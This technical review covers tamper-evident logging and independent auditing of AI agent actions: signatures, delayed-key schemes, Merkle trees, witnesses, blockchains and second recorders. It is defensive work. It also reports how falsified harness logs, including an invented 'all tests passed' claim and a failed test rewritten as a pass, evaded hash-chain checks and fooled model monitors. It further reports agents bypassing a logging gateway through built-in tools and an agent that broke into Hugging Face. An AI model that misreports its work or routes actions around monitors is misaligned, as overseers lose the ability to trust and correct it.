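The notary's overhead grows because each request repeats the conversation so far. Model size hardly affects it. A few extra seconds are acceptable for the agent in the case study, which makes occasional trades, but less so for one that makes hundreds of calls in a session. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes the overhead of proving whole requests and responses as prohibitive for its design, a gateway between agents and online services.

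People who rely on a notary must still trust it, because the notary and the client could together invent a session. Grigor and colleagues note that a thief with the notary's signing key could also undermine the proofs. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) corrects the common belief that anyone can check such a proof without trusting anyone. Only people who trust the verifier that witnessed the session have reason to accept the proof.

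In April, TLSNotary (2026) announced a simpler method in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic. The client holds all the session keys, but it cannot substitute other messages later because the verifier saw the originals. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* explains that an auditor who runs the verifier herself need not worry about collusion. An attacker who controls the network between her and the server could still redirect the connection to a fake server. Requests also come from the verifier's address, which some servers may block.

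The joint method may soon need a new design. PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, lists support for TLS 1.3 (the current version) as paused on its roadmap. DECO's handshake also depends on adding two shares of an elliptic-curve secret, and the post-quantum methods replacing elliptic curves do not allow this simple addition.

None of these methods shows that a recording is complete. Grigor and colleagues concede that an operator can withhold proofs or reuse old ones. *VCT* (2026) raises a related problem with chat services, where users can regenerate answers, edit earlier questions and delete messages. A firm could ask the same question twenty times and present only the answer that suited it, with a valid proof.

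The provider could avoid most of this machinery by signing its responses. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks for such a signature or a link that would show others what the server returned. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a signature that also names the model. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a service that already signs every response, but the signature covers the network number, model name, prompt and output joined with no separators. If a user's prompt ends with "pay 9200 euros", somebody could move those words to the start of the output so that the model seems to have written them, and the signature would still be valid.

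*AEX* (Guan, 2026) avoids this by computing separate fingerprints of the request and the response, each in canonical JSON. The provider signs both fingerprints together. If the response arrives in pieces, a hash chain links them so the client can detect a missing piece. According to Guan, the signature shows that the provider vouched for this response to this request, but not that the response is true, that a particular model produced it or that the provider added no hidden instructions.

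## Letting outsiders verify: signatures, delayed keys and checkpoints

An auditor can check a log without being able to forge it only if she lacks something the harness has. With digital signatures this is the private key, while with delayed disclosure it is each key until it is too late to use it for a forgery. With an outside checkpoint, somebody the operator does not control receives a copy of the log's latest hash. This is the only one of the three methods that also restrains the operator.

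### Signing entries

The log itself changes little. Instead of a tag, the harness computes

S(n) = Sign(private key, n ‖ entry(n) ‖ h(n−1))

where h(n−1) is the hash of the previous record. The auditor checks S(n) with the public key, which she must get from somewhere other than the log, or an intruder could replace both. A new auditor can check old entries immediately.

In the dispute over entry 3, the auditor could not have signed the version that names the newspaper. If that version has a valid signature, either the firm signed it or somebody stole the firm's key. But the firm can also sign a new entry 3 at any time, so its own version may have a valid signature too. The judge would then know that someone with the firm's key had signed both versions, but not which came first.

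Signatures take more space than tags, and the newer post-quantum methods take much more:

| Seal | Bytes per entry | Total for 10,000 entries | What its security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | 32 | 0.3 megabytes | A hash function and a shared secret |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 | 0.6 megabytes | An elliptic curve |
| ML-DSA signature, smallest version | 2,420 | 24 megabytes | Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions |
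| SLH-DSA signature, smallest version | 7,856 | 79 megabytes | A hash function |

*HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which person authorised an agent's task, reports that verifying an Ed25519 signature takes under 100 microseconds. At that speed, an auditor could check a million entries in less than two minutes, compared with about five seconds using HMAC. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measured a design that checks agents' identities and permissions and signs their logs, but doesn't detect truncation, where entries are removed from the end of a log. All the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, or 0.02% of a one-second model call.

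If a hash chain links the entries, one signature on the latest hash covers everything before it, so the harness doesn't have to sign every entry. It can sign once a minute and use HMAC tags to protect the entries in between.

### Signing keys that change

A thief with the private key can rewrite and re-sign the whole log, so signing keys need forward security too. A simple method is to create a new key pair every hour, sign the new public key with the old private key, and erase the old private key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) showed how to separate writing a forward-secure log from checking it, so verifiers no longer need a secret that would let them write entries.

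Later schemes also combine the signatures into one for the whole log, much as Ma and Tsudik's scheme combines tags. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) describes LogFAS, which also protects against someone cutting entries from the end of the log. Before logging starts, a key centre signs every possible entry count. The harness releases the signed count for 900 with entry 900 and erases the one for 899. An intruder who then breaks in and cuts the log to 880 entries has no signed count for 880.

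The same paper compared LogFAS with Logcrypt, with ordinary forward-secure MACs, and with BAF, which the same researchers describe in *BAF and FI-BAF* (2012) as a scheme for devices with little computing power:

| Scheme | Sealing one entry | Checking 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| MAC with changing keys | 0.004 milliseconds | 0.002 seconds |
| BAF | 0.007 milliseconds | 2.05 seconds |
| LogFAS | 1.2 milliseconds | 0.075 seconds |
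| Logcrypt | 2.05 milliseconds | 15 seconds |

The tests used an older processor and key sizes that are now too small, so the ratios matter more than the times. BAF seals almost as fast as a MAC but leaves most of the work to the auditor. LogFAS does the reverse, and an auditor can check 10,000 entries in 0.098 seconds. Its key centre takes about 50 seconds to prepare the keys for those entries and holds the secret used to generate them, so an operator that ran the centre could rewrite any log. For a harness that writes 10,000 entries a day, a new key pair every hour is simpler and fast enough.

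### Signatures that have to last

Ed25519 uses a 255-bit elliptic curve, and the December announcements cast doubt on curves of about this size. If someone breaks the curve, neither old nor new signatures can be trusted. *AuthGuard-R* names ML-DSA as a standardised post-quantum alternative. SLH-DSA is the more cautious choice for an archive because, like HMAC, it relies only on a hash function. Its signatures are too large to attach to every entry, but adding one every ten minutes takes only 1.1 megabytes a day.

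An operator can keep an old log signed with Ed25519 trustworthy by having an outsider record its hash before anyone breaks the signature scheme. The hash shows that the entries existed by the date it was recorded, even after the signatures become easy to forge.

### Publishing the key afterwards

*Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes a scheme that lets any number of receivers check ordinary MACs without being able to forge messages to one another. The sender computes the MACs with a key that only it holds and publishes the key a little later. Receivers accept only messages that arrived before the key became public.

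The harness prepares the keys in reverse. It picks a random last key, K(N), and hashes its way back to the start:

K(i) = F(K(i+1))

The harness signs K(0) and gives it to every auditor, then uses K(1), K(2) and so on, one for each interval. Anyone who learns K(6) can compute K(5) but not K(7). The forward-secure chains described earlier work in the opposite direction, so a thief can compute later keys but not earlier ones. TESLA can safely reveal earlier keys because receivers no longer accept messages authenticated with them. The harness computes the tags for interval 6 with a separate MAC key derived from K(6), not with K(6) itself.

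In this example, intervals last one minute, starting at 10:00, and each key is published two intervals after its own interval begins. Entry 5 falls in interval 6, so K(6) becomes public at 10:08. The auditor knows that her clock is at most five seconds behind the harness's, and it happens to be exactly right.

| Time | What happens | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06:30 | The harness seals entry 5 and sends it | Nothing yet |
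| 10:06:31 | Entry 5 arrives | She stores it, because the harness's clock can't be past 10:06:36 and the key is still secret |
| 10:08:00 | The harness publishes K(6) | She hashes K(6) to confirm that it leads back to a key she trusts, then checks the tag and accepts the entry |
| 10:09:00 | An intruder uses K(6) to send an entry 5 with another payee and a correct tag | She rejects it, because the key is already public |

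In general, she computes the latest interval that the harness could have reached when the message arrived:

x = ⌊(T + D − T₀) / L⌋

T is the arrival time on her clock, D the most her clock can be behind the harness's, T₀ the start of the first interval and L the length of an interval. She keeps a message from interval i only if x is less than i + d, where d is the disclosure delay in intervals. A genuine entry 5 that arrived at 10:07:57 would fail this test, because the harness's clock might already show 10:08:02. A slow network can therefore make her discard genuine entries, but not accept false ones.

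A slow clock can make her accept a forgery. If hers is really three minutes behind, the forgery sent at 10:09 seems to arrive at 10:06, and she accepts it. A fast clock only makes her reject genuine entries. To find a safe value for D, she notes her own time, then asks the harness for its time over an authenticated connection. She subtracts her time from the harness's and adds an allowance for drift. An attacker who delays her request only makes D larger, which is safe.

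For agent logs, TESLA's main weakness is that it proves an entry's origin only to people who received the entry in time. By the time an auditor opens the log months later, anyone could have made the tags, so, as Perrig and colleagues state, a receiver cannot prove a message's origin to a third party. The delay matters less to a monitor because she can read an entry at once and check it later, unless she has to decide within seconds whether to stop a payment. Symmetric methods were 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as signatures in 2005, but verifying a signature now takes under a tenth of a millisecond, so most harnesses have little to gain from TESLA.

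### Readable messages from satellites

TESLA is more useful where bandwidth is scarce. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, broadcasts its satellites' positions and clock data unencrypted so that any receiver can use them. Its authentication service, OSNMA, adds TESLA tags so that receivers can detect false data. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), each participating satellite has 600 bits for OSNMA every 30 seconds, and one Ed25519 signature would take 512 of them. Receivers instead check at least 40 tag bits for each set of data, and the satellites transmit a signature only for the root key, in pieces over a longer period. A 40-bit tag would be short for a log, but a forger has to guess an OSNMA tag before the satellites release its key.

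*Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) limits clock error to 30 seconds for ordinary tags and 330 seconds for the slower tags that receivers with worse clocks can use. Navigation receivers normally get the time from the satellites, so an attacker who records the signal and replays it with a slowly growing delay can hold back the receiver's clock until it accepts forgeries. Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024), in *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, therefore require a separate clock that the receiver sets over a two-way connection.

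OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a tachograph that supports it (European GNSS Service Centre, *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, 2026). The tachograph uses the data immediately, so it does not matter that anyone could forge the same message a minute later.

### Leaving a hash with an outsider

An operator that has all the keys can rewrite its log despite signatures or TESLA, but not without the change being detectable if there is a checkpoint outside its control. If the firm's insurer receives the hash of the chain at 10:10, the firm can't change entry 5 at noon without producing a different hash. The keys don't help the firm, because it would need a second history with the same SHA-256 hash. The insurer needs only the 32-byte hash, the entry count and the time of arrival, not a key or the entries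 themselves.

Entries remain open to rewriting until the next checkpoint arrives. Their number is at most

entries per minute × (minutes between checkpoints + minutes of delivery delay)

If delivery is immediate, the average exposure is:

| Time between checkpoints | One harness, 10,000 entries a day | Shared log of 1,000 such harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 | 6,944 |
| 10 minutes | 69 | 69,444 |
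| 1 hour | 417 | 416,667 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 10 million |

An agent's call rate can rise well above its average. If it makes 600 calls in one minute, up to 600 entries are left open, so the harness should send a checkpoint after a minute or after 100 entries, whichever comes first. It could also send one before each payment. The recipient should raise an alarm when a checkpoint is late, because the operator may be delaying it to gain time to alter the log.

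If the operator deletes every copy of the log, the insurer can use the checkpoint to prove that a log of 1,000 entries existed, but not what it contained.

### Tree-shaped logs

To check one entry against a checkpoint in a hash chain, an auditor needs every record from that entry to the checkpoint, or at least each record's hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, report that this can take up to 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 kilobytes for their tree-shaped log.

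The tree is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. In a log of eight entries, the harness hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, then each pair of those results, until a single hash, the root, remains. The root serves as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: h6, h78 (which covers entries 7 and 8) and h1234. The auditor computes:

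h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)

h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result matches the checkpoint, entry 5 was in the log when the operator sent the checkpoint. She can check this without seeing the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The tree also allows a short proof that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor holds the root from when the log had four entries, which is h1234. The operator gives her the root for eight entries and the hash h5678. She combines h1234 with h5678 and gets the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged. Proofs for other log sizes need a few more hashes, but never the whole log. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine made the signatures.

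The details of how the tree is built matter, as do those of the encoding. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds a copy of the last leaf to any batch whose size is not a power of two, so a batch of three entries has the same root as a batch of four in which the third appears twice. The sequence numbers in their records reveal the copy, but a verifier who did not check them could believe that a single payment had been made twice.

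### Witnesses against a second history

An operator could keep two logs, show one to its customers and the other to its auditors, and send each group checkpoints that match the log it sees. Each log would pass every check its group made. To detect this, Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the checkpoints they receive and demand proof that each later one extends the earlier ones.

A witness stores the latest checkpoint of each log it follows. When a new one arrives, the witness asks for proof that entries have only been added to the log, and signs the checkpoint only if the proof is correct. Once an honest witness has signed a checkpoint of the log in which entry 3 names outside counsel, it will not sign a later checkpoint of the log in which that entry names the newspaper. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* notes that witnesses do not judge what a log contains.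 They need to see only hashes and sizes, so a law firm can use them without disclosing anything about its clients.

One witness might collude with the operator, so readers can require signatures from several. If they require N signatures from a shared pool of M witnesses, any two sets of signers have at least 2N − M members in common. With seven out of ten, the overlap is at least four, so the operator would need at least four dishonest witnesses to get two histories signed. This protection disappears if groups of readers rely on different pools, because the operator could then show each pool a completely different tree without anyone noticing, according to a post on the mailing list for Sigsum, one such log system.

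An operator that shows two groups different versions of its log must permanently prevent them from comparing those versions, because no proof can reconcile the two histories. The IETF draft *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), which covers logs of users' public keys, describes such a split as permanent and easy to detect.

Designers have begun to adapt these methods for agents. *Right to History* (2026) applies tree-shaped logs to agents' actions at the operating-system level. Mih (2026) proposes an Internet standard in which operators run their own logs while outside witnesses check and keep the logs' checkpoints. In *AIREP* (2026), the witness signs the log's identity, its length, the latest sequence number and hash, and the time. The signed length exposes truncation, and the signed time prevents anyone from passing off an old checkpoint as current. Operators could use the set of compatible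 tools and public infrastructure for tree-shaped logs that Valsorda describes, which protects against split views better than the logs that browsers use to check websites' certificates.

### Timestamps and blockchains

A timestamp authority offers a simpler service. It receives a hash, adds the time and signs both, usually in the format set by the Internet standard RFC 3161. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes the result as evidence that data existed before a particular time. Unlike a witness, the authority does not compare the hash with earlier ones, so the firm could have two versions of entry 3 stamped at 10:04 and produce whichever suits it years later. The firm would need to plan this in advance, but the second stamp costs almost nothing.

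A public blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so no single party can easily rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues store a 32-byte root on one after every 100 events. Their full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain JSON, and used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. They measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and projected the price of covering 100,000 events. It would be $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Storing a root after every ten events would raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95.

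Their test also included forks, in which a second recorder continues the log differently from some point. The checker found all ten forks with the blockchain and none without it. This shows the value of an outside checkpoint but not of a blockchain in particular, since any independent party with a copy of the original roots could have made the same comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave testing such an alternative for future work.

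There is little other evidence. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes blockchain checkpoints for agents but acknowledges that timestamp services or tree-shaped logs could do the same job, and reports no measurements. *Mandato* (2026) plans to measure the resources needed to check a million records against outside checkpoints. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), which is not about agent logging, used both an RFC 3161 authority and Bitcoin to timestamp the records of an experiment. When the paper reported on its 76 Bitcoin proofs, 71 had reached a block. The authority's receipts don't require waiting for a block, and anyone can check them offline.

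Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a blockchain mainly because the parties to a dispute do not need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. This advantage is real but smaller than it seems, because a verifier still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator's recorder. Otherwise, the operator could publish a second history from another account. They propose that the operator announce the account separately, for example in a signed document, and that verifiers treat the first root for each batch as the valid one. Everyone must therefore have the same announcement, and witnesses solve this same problem for checkpoints. In addition, Ethereum accounts sign with a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a forger who broke that curve could publish roots in the operator's name.

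A blockchain removes the dependence on a few named organisations, which might close, collude or lose their records. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamp authority or a tree-shaped log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties already have a relationship. Two firms whose agents trade regularly can name several witnesses in their contract, and a blockchain would add little. Firms that have never dealt with each other may have no such contract, and for them $2.30 for 100,000 entries is a small price for a checkpoint that neither side controls.

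## Who writes the log: omissions and false entries

Even a checkpoint that nobody controls preserves only what the harness submitted. If the bank moves 9200 euros and the harness writes 1200 in entry 5, the tag, the chain and the checkpoint all protect the wrong amount. If the harness omits the payment, there is no entry to protect.

A deleted entry is easy to confuse with one that the harness never wrote. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logger that runs inside an agent and links its records in a hash chain. Zorz writes that the chain cannot prove that the logger recorded everything, and that closing this gap requires an outside witness who stores the number of records and the latest hash. Such a witness can expose a later deletion, but not an action that the logger skipped, because that action was never counted.

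### Sixteen frameworks with a single writer

Dai and colleagues read the source code of sixteen frameworks for running agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Only three of the frameworks keep an append-only log, and one of these adds a checksum that it computes itself.

A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other one partial credit. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit leaves out closed-source products, such as Claude Code, and operators who build their own gateway around a framework.

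Dai and colleagues tested whether a seal can detect falsification by the program that writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of the coding harness aider, then modified aider to write false logs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, saying that all the tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Because the harness seals whatever it has just written, a single run would have been enough to show this, and an HMAC or a signature would have given the same result.

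A harness can also leave things out by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If a reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the prompt. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved logs, and 19 of the 28 logs lacked at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two.

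SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so these logs may still list every action that took effect, but they do not record everything the model tried to do. If the law firm's agent asked for a payment to an unknown account in the same reply as two harmless file reads, a log of this kind would contain no trace of the payment request, which an investigator would want to see. Across 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

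### What readers notice

Perhaps a careful reader could spot such problems from the log alone. To find out, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and made one change in each copy, by removing, rewriting or inventing a passage. They refined their method until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one, so cruder tampering would be easier to notice. Each reader then judged one version at a time:

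| Reader | Altered logs that the reader flagged | Unaltered logs that the reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's detection rate was high mostly because it flagged logs indiscriminately. Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice, where most logs are genuine. If ten logs in a thousand had been altered, Claude would flag about 56, and only five of those would be altered. Claude was no better at detecting large changes than small ones.

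Neither Claude nor DeepSeek could reliably tell when a harness had left out a reply. When Dai and colleagues asked whether the aider logs were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of the 14 faithful ones. Both did better with the invented paragraph about the tests, possibly because the log contained no matching test output. Claude rejected it every time and DeepSeek 11 times out of 14. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A monitor that summarises logs would therefore repeat the false statement.

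The logs were still useful, since the three models named the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91% of runs. But the models misjudged how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. Claude estimated the share at 87% when it was 69%, and Gemini estimated it at 96% when it was 41%. Even the true shares are generous, because they include tool output that the harness had filed.

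### A record from outside the harness

The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose is a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. A harness has to call the model and has to act on its surroundings, so they placed a recorder at each of these two points:

1. The harness can reach the model only through a proxy, which stores every request and every reply. Tool results pass through it too, because the harness sends them to the model with its next request.
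2. A separate process records every program that starts, the exit code with which it ends (normally zero for success), and every file that changes.
3. Both recorders write to an append-only table, here called the ledger, whose rows form a hash chain. A public timestamp authority stamps the latest hash.
4. After the run, a program splits the harness's log into units, such as one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or one tool result. It then compares the units with the ledger in both directions.

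An omission is a unit that appears in the ledger but not in the log. Dai and colleagues use the term "reverse check" for the search for units in the log that never appeared in the ledger, which are inventions or rewrites. Suppose the model issues a call to email news@example.com, but the harness writes counsel@example.org in entry 3. The search for omissions finds that the call to email the newspaper is missing from the log, and the reverse check finds that the email to counsel is not in the ledger.

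The comparison requires a rule for each log format, between 15 and 26 lines of code, that marks where one unit ends and the next begins, but no judgement about whether an entry looks plausible. Harnesses also write some text into the log themselves, such as error notices that never reach the model, and the rules need exemptions for this text. An exemption depends on a unit's position in the log and never on its wording, since a forger could copy the wording.

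### Alterations found, false alarms and misses

The two checks found all 28 falsehoods in the aider test. For a harder trial, Dai and colleagues ran the five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, altered the resulting logs as before and applied the checks:

| Logs | Altered logs found | Unaltered logs that the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable, since the check could consult the originals |
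| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, read one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exemptions chosen beforehand |
| Runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs with GPT-5.5 on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate for the DeepSeek runs is hard to interpret because it depends on which exemptions are applied. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, the reverse check flagged almost a third of the genuine logs. Most of these alarms were harmless and occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy never sees it. Dai and colleagues had exempted this case for one log format beforehand, and they extended the exemption to two more formats after reading the logs. That extension and two further exemptions reduced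 the number of false alarms to one.

The GPT-5.5 runs give a fairer test, because Dai and colleagues published the rules to their code repository before the first run. To check that the rules were not too lenient, they also compared 199 genuine logs with the ledger of a different task, and the reverse check flagged every one. Still, no false alarms in 140 logs is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 sessions a day would get about 20 false alarms a day.

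The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs. All 15 came from SWE-agent and lacked tool calls that the model had made, so the reports were correct. However, an operator using SWE-agent would get such a report for about half of its runs and would have to fix the harness before the reports were useful.

The checks missed six alterations in the DeepSeek runs. Three were invented entries whose text matched something already in the ledger, and two were in parts of the log that the rules do not cover. In the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, one of the two misses changed a failed test to a passed one in a run's last tool result, which the proxy cannot observe. In the later runs, the scoring program that Dai and colleagues had prepared could not at first parse one harness's database export. Five of the 52 detections were omissions that the program found only after they corrected the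 decoding.

Dai and colleagues then gave a language model the complete rules and asked it to add false entries that the checks would miss. The original check caught 65 of 100 attempts over two rounds. The other 35 all exploited a single gap. They closed this gap after the first round, and the repaired check caught all 50 attempts in the second, which used new logs. However, the repaired check also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 genuine logs from one harness, where the original had raised none. A determined attacker with more time might well find other gaps.

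Dai and colleagues showed the need for two recorders by modifying a harness to change a failed test's output to a pass before forwarding it. The model, the log and the proxy all received the same false result, so comparing them revealed nothing. But the process recorder had the test program's exit code, which still indicated failure. It detected the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change, and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

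The ledger needs 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checks. As Dai and colleagues stored it, it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log file at every step and the system kept each version. The proxy added about one millisecond to each model call. Storage and delay are therefore no obstacle for most operators. It is less certain how well the results apply elsewhere, since all the tasks were programming tasks of at most seven minutes and a single team ran everything.

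The actions of an agent that sends email and pays invoices, unlike those of a coding agent, take effect on other organisations' computers. If the model asked for a payment of 1200 euros, the proxy would record the request, and the process recorder would record that some program ran and ended normally. Neither would record how much the bank moved, so the auditor also needs a record from the bank.

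### Four emails at the gateway, three in the log

Zhao explains why an auditor needs such outside records, however good the seal on the log is. The argument concerns claims of the form "every action of this kind complied with the policy". An auditor can judge such a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The auditing method is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

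Let w₁ and w₂ be two possible histories of the same month, and let R(w) be the records that the auditor would receive if history w had taken place. Her verdict V depends only on the records, so

if R(w₁) = R(w₂), then V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂))

Suppose the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. A sound method then has to return "undecidable" in both, because "supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.

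A signed log alone always leaves her in this position. A month in which every email complied produces the same log, byte for byte, as a month with those emails plus one that broke the policy and that the harness did not record. The tags, signatures and checkpoints are also identical. No method that reads only the log can therefore return "supported", however strong the cryptography or intelligent the reader.

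The proof assumes that the agent could have sent the added email without it being recorded. If the auditor had evidence that the agent could send email only through a recorded route, she could rule out the second history. That evidence would have to come from outside the log, for example from the network's configuration and a test of it.

Zhao applies the argument to the firm whose log contains three external emails with attachments while its mail gateway shows four. The firm's policy says that a person must approve every such email from the agent in advance. The approval must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a separate server stores the approvals. Suppose the three logged emails all have one, while the server holds none for the fourth. It looks as if the agent broke the policy, but three explanations fit the records:

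| What happened | Did the agent send the fourth email? | Did every email from the agent comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent it by a route that the harness does not record | Yes | No |
| The harness recorded it, and somebody removed the entry and sealed the log again | Yes | No |
| An employee sent it from the account that the agent also uses | No | Yes |

The gateway recorded only the account, so its log is the same in all three cases and the verdict is "undecidable". If it had also recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could tell the employee's email from the agent's. If an employee had sent the email, the gateway's log could help support the claim, provided that the log was complete for the month and every email from the agent had an approval. If the agent had sent it, the log would contradict the claim, but the auditor would still not know whether the harness had failed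 to write the entry or somebody had removed it. An earlier checkpoint that counted four emails would settle that.

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. In the same example, the agent emails a document to a journalist after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The gateway shows the delivery, the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it, and the approval server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval. This one email refutes the claim for the whole month, even if other records are missing. The click does not count as evidence of approval because the only record of it comes from the agent's own interface.

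Zhao's case is hypothetical, but the proof does not need measurements. The proof's main limitation is that it assumes the operator's side may leave out actions but never invents them. The experiments by Dai and colleagues show that a harness can easily write false entries too. The auditor should therefore check the gateway's and harness's logs against each other in both directions. An email that is in the gateway's log but missing from the harness's log points to an omission. An email that the harness logged as "delivered" but the gateway refused or never received points to a false entry.

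### Ways around the second writer

Both the proof and the experiments rely on a second writer that the agent cannot avoid. The gateway tests in *aiAuthZ* show how this assumption can fail, because the gateway receives only the calls sent to it. When two agent programs kept their built-in tools for files, commands and the web, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log would still have passed verification, despite having no entry for the action.

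*aiAuthZ* offers three defences. One is a program that searches the configuration files of common agent software for overlapping tools. Another is to put the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all passwords and access keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it cannot log in to anything important. The law firm could apply the last two to its payments fairly easily, because only the gateway would hold the bank's credentials. Email is harder to protect, because an agent with a web browser may be able to send the summary through a free webmail site without going through the firm's mail gateway.

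Dai and colleagues enforced a similar restriction in their GPT-5.5 runs. Each harness ran in a closed network environment whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection bypassed it. The two recorders also had separate database accounts. In the earlier runs they had shared one, and the harness had inherited its login details. A dishonest harness could have used these to add made-up rows to the ledger in support of its own false entries. None of the five did, but an operator who copied the early design would still be exposed to this attack.

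Preventing the harness from writing to the ledger does not restrain the operator, who owns the database. The operator can remove the protection, rewrite the ledger to match the log and compute a new chain. If the auditor has copies of outside timestamps on the old chain, they would limit this to recent rows. An operator who planned ahead could still run a proxy that never recorded certain calls.

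For the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues therefore asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls. These also matched, but the other 158 calls could not be checked against a record outside the operator's control. The provider can also confirm only what passed between the harness and the provider's own model. It has no record of calls to another company's model or of what the harness did with a reply.

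Whether a second writer is independent depends on whom the auditor suspects. Zhao counts a mail gateway as independent if another team at the firm runs it. This is reasonable if the auditor suspects a faulty agent or a careless developer, but not enough if the firm's management wants to hide an email, because management can give orders to that team too.

| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it misses | Who could falsify its record |
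|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy between harness and model | The tool calls that the model asked for | Whether the calls took effect | The operator |
| Recorder of programs and files | Which programs ran and how they ended | What happened on other organisations' servers | The operator |
| The firm's mail gateway | Recipient and attachment of each email through the firm's server | Email through other services | The firm |
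| The model provider's copies | The same calls as the proxy | Calls to other models, and calls it did not store | The provider |
| The bank's statement | Payee and amount of each payment | Payments through other banks | The bank |

The bank and the provider are the most useful witnesses against the operator, and both already keep their own records. Neither records every action, so an operator who wants to support a broad claim needs a separate witness for each kind of action. A false story is harder to maintain when more organisations must agree on it, but the auditor has to be able to obtain their records. An autonomous agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took about 17,600 actions over five days. The company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, according to Brian Kuan, who wrote the logger that Zorz describes.

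A second record also duplicates confidential information, so Zhao recommends that it contain only the fields needed to settle the claim. The mail gateway's record, for example, needs the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, but not the contract itself.

### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logging but, as Zhao points out, does not specify who should write the records. A log written only by the harness could therefore contain every event Article 12 requires and still leave an auditor unable to support a claim about the agent.

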